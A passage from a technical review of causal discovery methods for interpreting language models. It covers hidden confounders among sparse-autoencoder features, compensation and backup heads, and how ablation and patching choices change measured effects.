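Omitting a feature is a more serious problem when it affects two of the measured features. Those two will be correlated, and the investigator may draw an edge between them even if neither influences the other. The residual stream makes this hard to avoid, because a feature in layer 3 can influence features in layers 9 and 12 by separate routes.

Measuring every SAE feature would still leave out the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear model could predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its norm, from the original activation. Much of the error is therefore systematic and likely to be correlated with the features. The error also affects later layers. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions made the network's predictions worse, and the part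 of the error that could not be predicted linearly caused a proportional share of the damage. A dependence between a feature and a later one may therefore come from information that the SAE failed to capture.

SAEs that keep only the K largest activations (TopK), like the one in Causal Concept Graphs, create another dependence between activations. Suppose feature D has the smallest activation kept, 2.0, and feature C just misses the cutoff at 1.9. If an earlier feature raises C to 2.1, D falls to zero. The earlier feature would then appear to affect D, even in an experiment, although the part of the residual stream that D measures has not changed.

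On average, this competition is weak. In a simplified version of that SAE, where exactly 13 of 256 features are active and each is equally likely to be active, the correlation between two features being active is −1/255, or about −0.004. The effect is much larger for two features that are often close to the cut-off on the same prompts.

### A slope of 0.91 and an effect of zero

A small example shows how far a hidden common cause can mislead. Let U be an early feature with variance 1. In a later layer, the network computes

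A = U + e,  B = U

where e has variance 0.1 and is independent of U. The output is Y = B. The investigator has measured A and Y, but not U or B. When she regresses Y on A, the slope is

Cov(Y, A) / Var(A) = 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Patching A has no effect on Y, since the network computes Y from B alone. The regression nevertheless looks excellent, because A explains 91% of the variance in Y. More data make things worse. If all the variables are Gaussian, typical 95% intervals for the slope are:

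| Prompts | 95% interval for the slope | Effect of patching A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.903 to 0.915 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9085 to 0.9097 | 0 |

Averaging over graphs does not prevent this error. A comes before Y, so the only two graphs are A → Y and the empty graph, and data from 100 prompts favour the arrow by about 10⁵¹ to 1. The posterior covers uncertainty about the arrows among the measured variables, but every graph in it leaves out B.

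If the investigator adds B to the data, the slope for A drops to zero and the slope for B is 1, as it should be. But Y is now an exact function of a measured variable, so the problems of determinism return. If she also adds U, which is identical to B, she can't tell from the data which of the two is the parent of Y. Measuring more features removes hidden causes, but also makes it more likely that some features determine others.

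Guo and colleagues give an even simpler case. The network holds two copies of the same number, x₁ = x₂, and its output is x₂. A regression on x₁ predicts that raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1, but the real effect is 0. The outputs would be the same on every prompt if the network computed

F = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₂

for any number t, and raising x₁ alone would then change the output by t. Observation is therefore compatible with every possible effect, positive or negative. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. If an average edit moves the activations in a direction in which the prompts never vary, observational data alone cannot determine the size or sign of its effect, unless we make strong assumptions about the network's response.

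If she measured both copies, a Bayesian regression's posterior for t would correctly stay wide, however many prompts she used. With only x₁ in the data, the posterior would concentrate on an effect of 1.

### How large the gap is in real networks

Guo and colleagues compared regression with intervention in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs at one layer of each. Across eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language, they used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 to test them. For each selected feature, they regressed the log-probability of the answer on the projection of the last token's residual stream onto the feature's direction. They then used gradients to calculate the effect of a small push in that direction. The effect was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the regression coefficient, depending on the model. When they made small pushes, the effects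 almost exactly matched those calculated from the gradients.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by statistical association with the answer hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap but is not separate evidence for it.

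Across single-feature ablations, the gradients predicted the correct sign of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regressions. The regressions could score worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. They predicted no effect for many features because those features were never active at the last token, the only position the regressions used.

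Omitted variables explain only part of the gap. The error from omitted variables was typically 41% to 59% as large as the coefficient, and the error from using a single slope for a curved response was typically 58% to 92% as large. Each regression used only one feature, so a graph method that adjusts for other measured features should reduce the omitted-variable error, and one that fits curves should reduce the single-slope error. Nobody has tested how much of either error would remain.

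### Methods for deterministic relations

Li and colleagues propose searching all graphs for the one with the best score instead of deleting lines one test at a time. They prove that with enough data this finds the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, if every graph that satisfies the Markov condition with the fewest possible arrows is Markov equivalent to the true one. This assumption is weaker than faithfulness and holds in some deterministic cases. Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂, with X₁ and X₂ independent, and that Z depends only on Y. Z needs one arrow if its parent is Y and two if its parents are X₁ and X₂, so the sparsest graph is correct.

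The method can't distinguish the chain X → Y → Z from Y ← X → Z when Y = f(X), because both graphs have the same number of arrows and are consistent with the data. It can therefore identify a feature that combines several inputs, but not one that copies a single input.

The score also becomes unreliable when a feature's parents predict it almost perfectly. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for linear models, includes the logarithm of the residual variance, which goes to minus infinity as the variance goes to zero. With 1,000 prompts, a parent set that leaves a variance of 10⁻⁸ has a likelihood about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of an equally large set that leaves 10⁻⁶, so rounding error could decide between them. *DGES* in the causal-learn software adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance by default. This keeps the score finite but doesn't show which of two perfect predictors is the cause.

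Searching all graphs is feasible only for a few variables. DGES, the faster method of Li and colleagues, restricts this search to variables in deterministic relations and their neighbours, and the software runs even this restricted search only if the user requests it. With enough features measured in a network, nearly all of them would be in such relations, so the restriction would barely reduce the search. Tetrad's *PCD*, a version of the PC algorithm, instead tries to detect deterministic relations and avoid the tests they would make misleading. Both methods assume no hidden common causes.

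### Models with hidden causes

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) allows for both problems at once. It treats each variable as a weighted sum of independent sources, some of which several variables share. If the sources are non-Gaussian, for example, a statistical method can separate them, and the arrows follow from which sources appear in which variables. The paper gives exact conditions under which the solution is unique.

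The method requires an effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. In the 0.91 example, B is a copy of U and Y is a copy of B, so the method does not apply. It also requires linear relations, which are at best an approximation in a transformer. BayCausal, the MCMC method for cyclic graphs, can also include hidden causes, but only Gaussian ones.

Hidden causes that are constant within each group of samples can be handled more simply. Günther and colleagues combine several data sets and add a variable that labels which data set each sample came from. Holding the label fixed removes the influence of anything that differs only between data sets. For prompts, the label could be the task or the template, which would remove confounding by a topic that never changes within a template. It cannot remove confounding by a hidden feature that varies between prompts in the same group.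 The label also determines any measured variable that is constant within each group, so Günther and colleagues have to choose their independence tests carefully to avoid the faithfulness problem again.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl et al., 2025) suggests treating a group of related measurements as one variable with many components. Deterministic relations and hidden causes inside the group then no longer matter. But independence tests become less reliable as the groups grow, and the result does not show which member of a group is responsible for an effect. If each group were a whole network layer, the graph would mostly repeat the order of the layers, which we already know.

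### Prompts that separate features

An investigator can also choose the network's inputs. In the 0.91 example, she could write pairs of prompts that change A but keep U the same. Y would then stay the same too, showing that A does not affect it. She would not need to measure B, as long as the prompts kept it constant.

The new prompts have to hold the hidden cause U nearly constant. If they reduce the variance of U from 1 to 0.1 while the variance of e stays at 0.1, the slope is still 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Even if they reduce the variance of U to 0.01, the slope is about 0.09. She also has to guess what U might represent, and changing a word to alter one feature usually alters many others.

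Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders have weaker requirements for the prompts, because they learn from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. Under certain assumptions, they recover each concept that varies, up to scale and order. But they cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. In Guo and colleagues' example, no choice of prompts can separate the two identical copies, because the network computes the same number for both on every input. Editing one copy directly would separate them, but it would put the network in a state that no prompt produces.

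## Can compensation hide a mediating feature?

Editing a feature directly avoids the confounding that biases a regression, but the measured effect can be small even when the feature contributes a lot. Suppose feature A adds 1.0 to a model's margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one) and also activates a later unit B, which subtracts 0.9. Removing A takes away the 1.0 but also stops B from subtracting 0.9, so the margin falls by only 0.1.

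Here, A's direct effect on the margin is 1.0 and its total effect is 0.1. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that multiplying a component's output by the model's output matrix gives approximately the direct effect, while ablation and patching give the total effect. A Bayesian graph that includes B can give both. The arrow from A to the margin has strength 1.0, and simulating an intervention on A, which includes the effects along every path, gives 0.1.

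### Paths that cancel

If B subtracted exactly 1.0, A and the margin would be uncorrelated, which would violate faithfulness. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near cancellation makes the connection hard to detect. Suppose A has variance 1, B also has an independent part with variance 0.1, and everything else adds 0.9 to the margin's variance. The correlation between A and the margin is then only 0.10, which again takes around 800 prompts to detect reliably. If the investigator has also measured B and holds it fixed, the correlation rises to 0.33 and about 70 prompts are enough, as long as she has not already discarded A for its weak individual correlation.

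Gradient estimates can miss such a feature even with direct access to the network. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies attribution patching, the gradient approximation that EAP applies to edges. If the gradient estimates A's effect through B as −0.98 instead of −0.9, an error of 9%, the estimated total is 0.02 instead of 0.1. The paper's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking B's layer leaves only A's direct effect of 1.0, which raises the average.

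They also checked whether cancellation explained the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among all components that had a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain it.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed compensation in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit and found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that can partly replace them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

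McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers suppressing the model's top prediction less than they normally do. Wang and colleagues had suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without it.

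McGrath and colleagues use two small models to explain how an ablation can have no effect. An input u sets x = u, and the output is y = x + f:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In both erasure and the self-repair model, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged. With erasure, f opposes x on every input, while in the self-repair model f is zero on every input and becomes active only when someone changes x. An observational method might therefore detect the compensation in erasure but not in self-repair.

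Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families while the models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the lost direct effect, but it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

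Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. An ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is gone. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

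### Deletion as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for more than half of each model's margin. Instead of only deleting the core's signal, they changed it by degrees and measured how later units responded. Each statement x has a partner x′ with the opposite truth value. If the core's activation is a(x) on the statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

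a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,  with m = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the core unchanged. At λ = 0, the core is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1, it has the partner statement's value, as in activation patching.

Every ablation sets the core to some value v, so it also has a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. If the activation is 4 on a statement and 1 on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of about −1.7, which goes well past the partner's value. If the two activations are 4 and 3, the dose is −7. Setting a neuron to zero on every prompt therefore gives a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. Replacing the activation with its average has the same problem. In GPT-2 small, the dose from this replacement averaged close to 0, but for one name mover 40% of the prompt pairs received a dose outside the range from −1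 to 1.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later unit. They gave the unit the activation it has on the partner statement, with the core there set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the core's signal reaches the verdict through this unit. The intercept "own" is the unit's contribution from other sources, with one value for true statements and another for false ones. Units with a negative slope are "counterweights". One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and an average intercept of −0.22. According to its fitted line, it subtracts 0.95 from the margin in the intact model and 0.22 at the halfway dose, and adds 0.51 when the core has the partner's value. A single straight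 line describes the neuron throughout, though a researcher who saw only the first and last of these values would think it had changed its behaviour to repair the damage.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. That proportion is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The 68 units' responses also may not be linear, since a unit qualified by its slope alone.

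A better test of the shape used doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the average contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines, and a quadratic curve gave a sixth. The responses are smooth and roughly linear, with a small but measurable curvature. Most level off beyond λ = −1, so the law does not cover many of the doses that a zero ablation gives.

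Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name movers of GPT-2 small, whose components other researchers had identified. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far, with a slope of −0.89, was a head already known for suppressing whichever token the model is about to predict. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response, which straightened when Ahmad and colleagues held the suppression head fixed along with the name movers.

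They note that ten heads is a small sample, and that the comparison with heads the intervention cannot reach depends heavily on measurements from the intact model. Without those measurements, one unreachable head passes the test and two reachable ones fail it. The main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer.

A negative slope also does not prove that a unit opposes the core in the intact model. One Mistral neuron has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero in the intact model and 0.19 when the core has the partner's value. "Backup" describes this neuron at least as well as "counterweight". Under the linear law, such a neuron responds gradually within the range of values that the core takes on natural prompts, so ordinary data may contain traces of the response.

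### Opposition between neighbouring layers

In some models, whole layers also partly oppose each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Phi. This mechanism therefore cannot explain the evidence on backup heads, which comes mostly from GPT-2 small.

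To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's addition before the later layer received it. The later layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the addition. The later layer cancelled some of the addition's main directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

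For a causal graph, this kind of opposition is mainly a problem of sample size and which layers to measure. If layer 9 cancels a direction that layer 8 wrote, a feature read after layer 8 may be nearly uncorrelated with anything in layer 12, unless layer 9 passed the information on in another form. An investigator who reads only layers 8 and 12 could miss the feature's role. Measuring layer 9 too and using more prompts would help, because the cancellation happens on natural inputs.

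### Backups that natural data cannot show

A backup that acts only after damage is harder to find. Suppose that a primary feature P and a backup B determine the output through

Y = P + B × max(0, 1 − 2P)

and that P lies between 0.8 and 1.2 on every natural prompt. The second term is then always zero, so Y equals P. Let N be an irrelevant feature that has the same activation as B on every prompt. On a prompt where P, B and N all equal 1, ablations give:

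| Features set to zero | Y |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| P | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| N | 1 |
| P and N | 1 |
| P and B | 0 |

A method that learns from natural activations would correctly conclude that Y follows P, but it would predict that ablating P lowers Y to 0, when the actual result is 1. The ablation alone would wrongly suggest that P does nothing. Patching P with a value from another natural prompt, such as 0.8, lowers Y by 0.2, which shows that P carries the signal.

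No measurement of the intact network distinguishes B from N, however large the observational data set. Gong and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can remain even if one knows each unit's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

The weights stay fixed when P is removed, so the equation for Y is the same before and after, although it may look as if the network changed its mechanism. This is consistent with the rule that an intervention leaves all other variables' equations alone. The data covered only values of P at which the backup term is zero, so predicting Y at P = 0 requires extrapolating beyond the observed states.

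A Gaussian process network may show little uncertainty even where it is wrong. Its uncertainty grows away from the data, but because the observed relationship is perfectly straight, the fitted length scale will be large and the network will extend the line with some confidence. Averaging over graphs does not help either, because an arrow from B to Y does not improve any prediction, so the posterior favours graphs without it.

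Which states count as unobserved depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, so a wider range of prompts may show what these heads can do. The heads are also somewhat active in the original task before any ablation. Gong and colleagues measured their combined direct contribution to the margin at 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after ablating the name movers, and the response grew as they removed more name movers. The documented cases therefore lie between McGrath and colleagues' two small models.

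### Removing components together

Joint interventions can reveal both kinds of compensation. When B opposes A, removing A while holding B at its original activation recovers the direct effect of 1.0. When B replaces P, the useful experiment is to remove both:

effect of removing P and B = effect of P + effect of B + interaction

In the table above, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect is in the interaction.

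Attention can be redundant in a similar way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value, 1, and ignores a third with value 0. Removing one of the first two makes the softmax shift all the attention to the other, so the output remains 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, where stopping only one of two soldiers does not save the prisoner. The gradient does not reveal the two positions' effect either, because raising one position's score increases its weight and lowers the other's by the same amount.

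Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* how much the result for a real head can depend on the rest of the network. They paired 1,000 name prompts with versions in which no name repeats. Inserting the normal output of the name mover L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9) into the changed runs raised the margin by 2.575, which is the pure indirect effect. Removing that output from the normal runs lowered the margin by only 0.294, which is the total indirect effect. Subtracting the pure effect from the total gives an interaction of −2.281 between this head and everything else. The head ranks first out of 144 by one measure and twelfth by the other.

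They then measured other heads again after ablating the name movers. The table shows how much each head adds to the margin.

| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L10H2, a backup head | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2, a backup head | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7, the suppression head | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Three other backup heads had about the same effect in both conditions, which suggests that they work alongside the name movers rather than replace them. Ahmad and colleagues also found slopes close to zero for two of these heads, although they used a different intervention.

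Groups of heads can change roles in the same way. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated, so no single value describes their contribution in both conditions.

Gong and colleagues turned this dependence into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The analyst chooses a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head, the algorithm measures how much ablating that head changes the model's output, once with the primary set intact and once with the primary set removed. It then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the primary set is removed. An irrelevant head has little effect in either condition, and an important head that is not a backup has a similar effect in both,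 so neither ranks high.

In GPT-2 small, the ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 66.5%, and measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 75.8%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the ranking's score fell to about 40%, which is below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage that does.

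They also tested whether the top eight heads did the repairing. After ablating the name movers, they froze these eight heads at their normal outputs to prevent them from responding. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, though that result varied widely. Adding the top eight heads to the primary circuit also reduced the difference between the circuit's and the whole model's responses to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

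The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next most likely candidates for the same role, which is a tougher comparison.

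Conditional co-ablation takes about two runs per candidate, which is feasible even for 16,000 SAE features. But the analyst has to know which set to remove, and the growth in a candidate's effect combines its interactions with every subset of that set. Three name movers have seven such subsets, and the score does not show which of them matters. Without a known primary set, even testing only pairs of features would take about 128 million joint ablations.

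## When is an intervention on a feature well defined?

Every ablation replaces an activation with another value, which the experimenter has to choose. For many variables, the experimenter also has to choose how to set that value, because there are several ways to do it and they have different effects. The notation do(X = x) omits this second choice because it is based on the assumption that there is only one way to set X to x.

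### One instruction, several actions

In an invented example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, researchers find that total cholesterol predicts heart disease and advise people to change it. They don't know that the total combines HDL, which protects the heart, and LDL, which harms it. The shares in the table follow from the example's assumption that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL.

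| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether the treatment raises HDL or LDL. Among people who already have a medium total, the probability is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1)/0.44 ≈ 0.61, which is not the risk in either group. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If its drug happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the estimated probability would be 0.1, and the data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total gives 0.8.

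Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the variable's new value does not determine the values of its underlying causes. The ambiguity does not always matter. If both combinations of HDL and LDL that give a medium total led to heart disease with probability 0.3, how a treatment reached that total would not affect the risk of heart disease, though it would still affect the risk of a disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether an intervention is well defined therefore depends on the outcome as well as the variable. The heart disease case also violates faithfulness, because heart disease is then independent of HDL and LDL given the total, and the graph does not imply that independence.

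Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, raised the same objection to real studies. People can reach the same body mass index by different means, such as diet or exercise, and their risk of death may depend on which they used. The studies did not specify the intervention, so Hernán and Taubman argue that the studies violate consistency, the condition that a person observed at X = x has the same outcome they would have had if someone had set X to x.

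Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that causes need not be manipulable to be meaningful. In his account, do(obesity = x) describes a hypothetical minimal intervention that changes obesity and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. It does not refer to diet or exercise. We cannot change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but we still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. He adds that anyone interested in a particular means of changing obesity can define a separate operator for it.

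Pearl's reply works when something in the system responds to the variable itself. A tyre wall responds to pressure, but in the cholesterol example the heart responds to HDL and LDL, not to their total. SAE features are closer to total cholesterol. The network's later layers read the residual stream h, and no part of the network reads the feature activation z, which the SAE computes from h afterwards. Many different vectors h give the same z, so "set the feature to 5" does not determine which h to write.

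The usual notation does not show whether an intervention is well defined. Ghassami and Shpitser (2021) point out in *Partially Intervenable Causal Models* that structural equations support well-defined and ill-defined interventions equally well. They develop models in which the investigator lists the variables she can intervene on, and they prove that such models still identify the effects of those variables. In a network, the coordinates of h clearly belong on the list, since setting one means writing a number to memory, but SAE features belong there only once the investigator has specified how the edit changes h.

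### What a feature edit moves

To set a feature with activation z and decoder direction d to a new value v, researchers usually write

h′ = h + (v − z)d

This is a special case of a rule in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which decodes the features with and without the change and adds the difference to h. Because the decoder is linear, the difference contains only the edited feature's term.

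If we run the encoder on h′, the readings of other features may change too, as in the earlier example of apparent feedback. Let wⱼ be the encoder's row for some other feature j, and bⱼ its bias. The pre-activation of j, the number that the encoder passes to σ, becomes

wⱼ·h′ + bⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ + (v − z)(wⱼ·d)

If the overlap wⱼ·d is 0.3 and the edit v − z is 5, the pre-activation of j rises by 1.5. If σ turns negative numbers into zero, a feature with a pre-activation of −3 stays off, one at −1 switches on with activation 0.5, and one at 2 rises to 3.5. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that feature j's effect on the encoder's score for feature i depends on wᵢ·dⱼ, which need not equal wⱼ·dᵢ, the overlap in the other direction.

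The edit can also fail to change the feature itself by the intended amount. If the feature's encoder row w and direction d have a dot product of only 0.8, an edit of 5 along d raises the feature's pre-activation by 4. We could enlarge the edit to 6.25 to get a rise of 5, but that would add a longer vector to the stream. Pearl's minimal intervention does not resolve this choice, because the smallest change to h that produces a given pre-activation is along w, while the standard edit is along d.

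We might instead require an edit to leave all other features unchanged. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give an everyday example of why this can be impossible. The hours a person spends on all activities in a day add up to 24, so nobody can exercise more without doing less of something else. If someone exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether they intervened on exercise or on work. The GPT-2 SAEs described earlier have a similar constraint. They compute about 32,000 pre-activations from 768 numbers, so fixing 768 of the pre-activations generally determines the rest. An edit can hold the few dozen active features constant, and perhaps keep most inactive ones below zero, but it can't change one pre-activation and leave all the others exactly as they were.

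Janzing and Garrido Mejia also describe a circularity. To check that an action intervenes only on X, one must know which other changes are consequences of X, and this requires the causal graph that the intervention was supposed to reveal. This problem does not arise for features of the same layer and position. The network's architecture rules out arrows between them, so any change in feature j's reading is part of the edit.

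These side effects matter more in some cases than in others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a limit on how much an edit can distort the model's output if the features' directions are almost orthogonal. But *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering a feature measurably affected many unrelated concepts, even with the best method it compared. Correlations between features and concepts had not indicated these effects.

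Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added one unit of a feature's direction to the residual stream, for 300 features in each of four models, and counted the features in a later layer whose activations changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2 small, this count tended to be higher for features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours (rank correlation 0.47). Duan treats all these changes as side effects, but some are probably the feature's own downstream effects, which a causal graph should include. Separating the two would require comparing this edit with other edits that give the feature the same measured activation.

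The same edit can also have different effects in different contexts. For the groups of features that Duan tested on new text, the average absolute cosine between the logit change in a given context and the feature's mean logit change was 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger model, the mean change therefore describes the edit's effect in a particular context rather poorly.

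For a vision model, one can test whether an edited state corresponds to a possible input. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) decodes the edited activations into an image and runs it through the same encoder. In one test, an edit that did not use an SAE direction raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the model, but the feature's reading from the new image was 18.5 lower than before. Edits along SAE directions were more stable.

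### Zero, mean, resampled and patched values

The choice of v matters as much as the direction. There are four common choices:

| Type | New value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average over a set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | the value on some other prompt |
| Patching | the value on a prompt chosen to differ in a particular way |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, even though it seems neutral. Zero is easier to justify for SAE features, which are zero on most prompts, than for neurons. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible. That constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from feeding the later layers a misleading value, which the paper calls "spoofing",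 and not from the information the ablation removed.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) shows how much the answers can differ. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". He picked 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much zeroing them reduced the margin between the right letter and the wrong one. He then replaced those neurons' activations in several ways.

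| Replacement | Median change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |

The reason is that these activations barely vary. Their median size is 2.53, and their median deviation from the neuron's mean on other questions is 0.12. Zero is therefore about 21 typical deviations from a typical activation on these prompts. If a neuron's activation is 2.53 on one question and 2.41 on another, zeroing it is a dose of about −41 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where patching in the other question's value is a dose of −1.

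The group of neurons had passed the usual checks. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed nothing, the effects of the chosen neurons added up almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But one neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, which is unexpected if it encodes knowledge about Paris. His selection method may have contributed, since ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours those with large activations, whether or not those activations vary.

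Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Zeroing these neurons removes a roughly constant signal that the model needs to answer well. Under the earlier definition of mediation, the neurons do not mediate the effect of changing one capital question into another, because their indirect effect is close to zero. They might mediate the effect of a different change, such as from a quiz to a story, but Yavuz did not test this. In his two-hop riddles, however, substituting values from another riddle did about as much damage as zeroing.

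A Bayesian causal graph would probably match the results of the swaps. The 12 neurons vary too little to explain much of the variation in the margin, so there would be little reason to draw arrows from them. Using the graph to predict the effect of zeroing them would give a badly wrong answer.

### States that no prompt produces

Values taken from real prompts do not guarantee a realistic state, because a patch combines values from two prompts. Grant and colleagues prove this with two coordinates. Suppose that all natural states lie in a disc with centre c and radius r, and take two of them, c + u and c + v. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives

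c + (u₁, v₂), at distance √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre

In the worst case, u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both states are on the edge of the disc, but the patched state (r, r) is r√2 from the centre, 41% further out than any natural state can be. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about one in ten patches between random pairs ends up outside it.

The problem also arises for shapes other than discs. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate patches always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If patches never leave the set, we can build any such combination by starting from one state and patching in the other coordinates one at a time, so the set must contain it. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

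Intervening on a feature often produces a combination of activations that the network never encounters, even though each value is ordinary by itself. For example, suppose that one feature is active on French text and another on German text, and that no prompt activates both. Patching the French feature into a German prompt then makes both active at once.

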